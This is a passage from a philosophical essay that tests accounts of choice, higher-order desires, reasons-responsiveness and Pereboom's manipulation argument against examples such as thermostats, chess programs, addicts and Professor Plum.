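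Yudkowsky gives a similar account of the word "could". While a chooser is deciding, its search labels certain outcomes as reachable through its own actions, and "I could" refers to these labels. They don't imply that physics leaves the outcome open. Computational Complexity (2005), a blog on theoretical computer science, makes the same comparison with a chess program that has not finished its calculation. The program's move is already fixed, but it still has options, and a person who hasn't decided seems to be in the same position.

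On this reading, neither the coin nor the stone has alternatives, because neither represents possible outcomes and compares them. This is the first reading of "could" that separates agents from coins without an observer having to decide beforehand which systems have wants, because preferences are part of the mechanism. It is also close to Drescher's choice machine, so it has the same difficulty with habits, which people act on without comparing anything.

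A search can be wrong about what is reachable. A man who stays in a room because he likes the company may consider leaving and decide against it, without knowing that someone has locked the door. McCarthy describes a separate sense of "can" that covers such cases. In this sense, what a system can bring about depends on its causal position in the world, not on how it works inside. We imagine that something else controls its outputs and ask what those outputs could achieve. No movement of the man's body would get him through the door, so he cannot leave. A thermostat set to 20° *can* heat the room to 25°, because the room would reach that temperature if the switch stayed on, even though the thermostat always turns it off sooner.

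Even together, the two senses wrongly imply that Danielle was free to take the blond puppy, since she considers both puppies and her hands could reach either one. They may still be acceptable as an account of whether she made a choice, because she did compare two options and take the one she preferred. An account of choosing can therefore succeed without being an account of freedom.

### Desires about desires

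Frankfurt distinguishes *first-order* desires, such as wanting a cigarette, from *second-order* desires, such as wanting not to want one. A person has a *second-order volition* when they want a particular first-order desire to move them to act. On Frankfurt's account, people act of their own free will if they act on the desire they want to act on, even if they had no alternative.

He illustrates this with two addicts. Both have an irresistible craving for a drug and some desire not to take it. The unwilling addict wants to act on his desire not to take the drug, so he does not act freely when he takes it. The willing addict wants to act on his craving and takes the drug freely, even though he could not have done otherwise.

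This is too strict a criterion for agency. A mouse presumably has no opinion about its hunger, but it still looks for cheese. Frankfurt used the term *wantons* for creatures that don't care which of their desires they act on, including animals and very young children. They lack free will on his account, but he never denied that they act. The unwilling addict also acts when he finds a dealer and buys the drug.

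A two-level structure is also easy to build. Suppose a thermostat has a comfort setting of 21° and a saving setting of 17°, and a further rule selects which should control the heater. If the selected setting does control the heater, the thermostat has a crude version of the willing addict's structure, but it seems no more of an agent than a thermostat with one setting. Calling the rule a desire about a desire requires first showing that the settings are desires.

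Frankfurt's critics also point out that a person can feel alienated from a second-order desire. A man may want his ambition to win and be horrified that he wants this. Adding a third level of desire doesn't solve the problem, because he could feel alienated from that desire too. Another criticism is that the theory ignores where desires come from. If the drug has damaged the willing addict's judgement and made him willing, it is much less clear that he takes it freely.

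### Responding to reasons

The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza base control on *responsiveness to reasons*. An action is under someone's control if it comes from a process that would have produced a different action in at least some cases where there was good reason to act differently. Someone who washes his hands because they are dirty would stop if the water turned out to be scalding, but someone with a severe compulsion might not.

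The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Frank Zappa playing the banjo, who would gladly switch to the guitar if Jimi Hendrix asked him to. Suppose, though, that Jerry Garcia wants to hear the banjo and would secretly manipulate Zappa if he were about to stop, so that Zappa would keep playing whatever Hendrix said. Fischer and Ravizza therefore look at the *mechanism* that actually leads to the action, here Zappa's ordinary deliberation. Without Garcia's interference, that mechanism would have responded to Hendrix's request, so Zappa controls his playing even though he has no alternative.

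Fischer calls this *guidance control*, in contrast to *regulative control*, which requires the ability both to do something and to refrain from it. Guidance control does not depend on whether the physics is deterministic, because it concerns how the same mechanism would behave in different circumstances.

Responsiveness to reasons tests for agency in much the same way as the experiments with changed consequences. If the cheese moves, the mouse has a reason to turn the other way, and a mouse that learns this will do so. A coin's probabilities stay the same no matter what depends on the result. But guidance control, unlike Kenton and colleagues' definition, does not require the decision rule to change. A chess program with a fixed procedure responds to a threat against its queen by moving the queen, and it would have made a different move without the threat.

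Responsiveness also comes in degrees. A thermostat responds only to the temperature at its sensor, so it keeps heating an empty or burning house as long as the sensor stays cold. The chess program responds to any arrangement of the pieces but not to an opponent's plea to lose on purpose. A person might respond to the plea, the fire or the heating bill. People argue about thermostats partly because thermostats respond to something that looks like a reason, but to very little else.

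It is hard to say what makes a fact a reason and not just an input. A compass needle responds to a magnet, and a waxed coin responds to the wax, but neither the magnet nor the wax is a reason. The cold is a reason to turn on the heater only if the goal is a warm room. Responsiveness to reasons presupposes a goal, so it cannot replace the comparison between explanations with and without one. But once we have a plausible goal, responsiveness is a good way to check it, because a system that really has the goal should respond to many different facts that bear on it.

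### Professor Plum and his neuroscientists

All these accounts of control face the *manipulation argument*, which the philosopher Derk Pereboom develops through four versions of a murder. In each version, Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons. He acts on a desire he endorses and would have refrained given strong enough reasons, so he meets the usual compatibilist conditions each time.

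- In the first case, neuroscientists control his states from moment to moment so that he reasons selfishly.
- In the second, they programmed him at the beginning of his life to reason in this way.
- In the third, a strict upbringing has the same effect.
- In the fourth, there is no manipulation, and Plum is an ordinary person in a deterministic world.

Pereboom claims that Plum is not responsible in the first case, and that no difference between neighbouring cases could make him responsible in one but not the other. If so, he isn't responsible in the fourth case either, and nobody in a deterministic world is responsible for anything.

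A compatibilist can reply by finding a relevant difference between the cases. Fischer and Ravizza require the mechanism behind an action to be the agent's own, which depends on the mechanism's history. They could deny that the mechanism in the first case is Plum's. But such a line is harder to draw between programming at birth and a very effective upbringing.

The philosopher Michael McKenna instead accepts that the cases are alike and argues in the opposite direction. He starts with the ordinary Plum, whose responsibility is at least an open question. If no step between the cases makes a difference to responsibility, it is also an open question whether the manipulated Plum is responsible. Both arguments use the same chain of cases, so which is more convincing depends on whether someone is more confident about the manipulated Plum or the ordinary one. McKenna's reply shows that the manipulation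 argument depends on a firm judgement about a very strange case, though it doesn't prove that Plum is responsible.

Even if Pereboom is right, his argument does not show that Plum lacks agency. In the second, third and fourth cases, Plum wants something, works out how to get it and does it, so an observer would predict him from his goals and beliefs. Chess programs resemble Plum in the second case, since programmers gave them their goal and methods from the start, but that is no reason to deny that they are trying to win.

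The first case is less clear. If the neuroscientists adjust each of Plum's thoughts to make sure that White dies, removing any pity he starts to feel, their goal may predict the outcome better than Plum's does. Plum then resembles the triangle that an experimenter pushed through a maze in Orseau and colleagues' tests, except that he has a mind of his own, which the neuroscientists have to work around.

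In a case by the philosopher Alfred Mele, Martians take over Norm's body with rays whenever he is about to carry out an intention, and make it move exactly as he intended, without his noticing. If he changes his mind, they let go at once. An observer could predict everything Norm's body does from his goals, and his intentions pass List's test for difference-making causes, because without them the movements would not occur. The Martians act more like an artificial limb than like Plum's neuroscientists. Cyr and Gilley are willing to grant that Norm acts, but insist that he could not have done otherwise, given his intentions and the rays.

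### Six systems and two questions

The table applies four of the criteria to the six test systems. The answers about coarse alternatives assume a description an ordinary observer might use.

| System | Coarse alternatives? | Compares options? | Responds to reasons? | Desires about desires? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair die | Yes | No | No | No |
| Robot that turns at walls | Few or none | No | Only if avoiding walls is a goal | No |
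| Thermostat | Few or none | No | To one kind | No |
| Falling stone | Some, such as when it lands | No | No | No |
| Chess program | Yes, if the description leaves out its code | Yes | To many, within the game | No |
| Person | Yes | Often | To very many | Yes |

Coarse alternatives give the worst result, since they favour the die over the thermostat. Requiring desires about desires picks out people but excludes the chess program and most animals. Comparing options gives the right answer for all five undisputed systems, but it excludes the thermostat as firmly as the stone, so it doesn't explain why people disagree about thermostats. Responsiveness to reasons explains that better. It is weakest on the robot, because an observer has to decide whether a wall is a reason to turn or only a trigger, and on the shorter description it is only a trigger.

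None of these criteria determines who is responsible. List treats free will as necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility, which also requires an ability to think in moral terms. He expects great apes to have free will but says that animals largely lack this ability. The philosopher P. F. Strawson connected responsibility with attitudes such as resentment and indignation, which people feel towards someone who has shown them ill will. A dog that steals a sausage has acted, but its owner would be mistaken to resent it as he might resent a thief.

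Legal cases can blur the difference between lacking free will and not being an agent. List uses a sleepwalker who causes harm as an example of someone who lacks free will at the time and whom judges do not hold responsible. That verdict leaves open whether the sleepwalker was acting as an agent. A sleepwalker who finds the key, unlocks the front door and walks around a parked car is responding to many facts about their surroundings.
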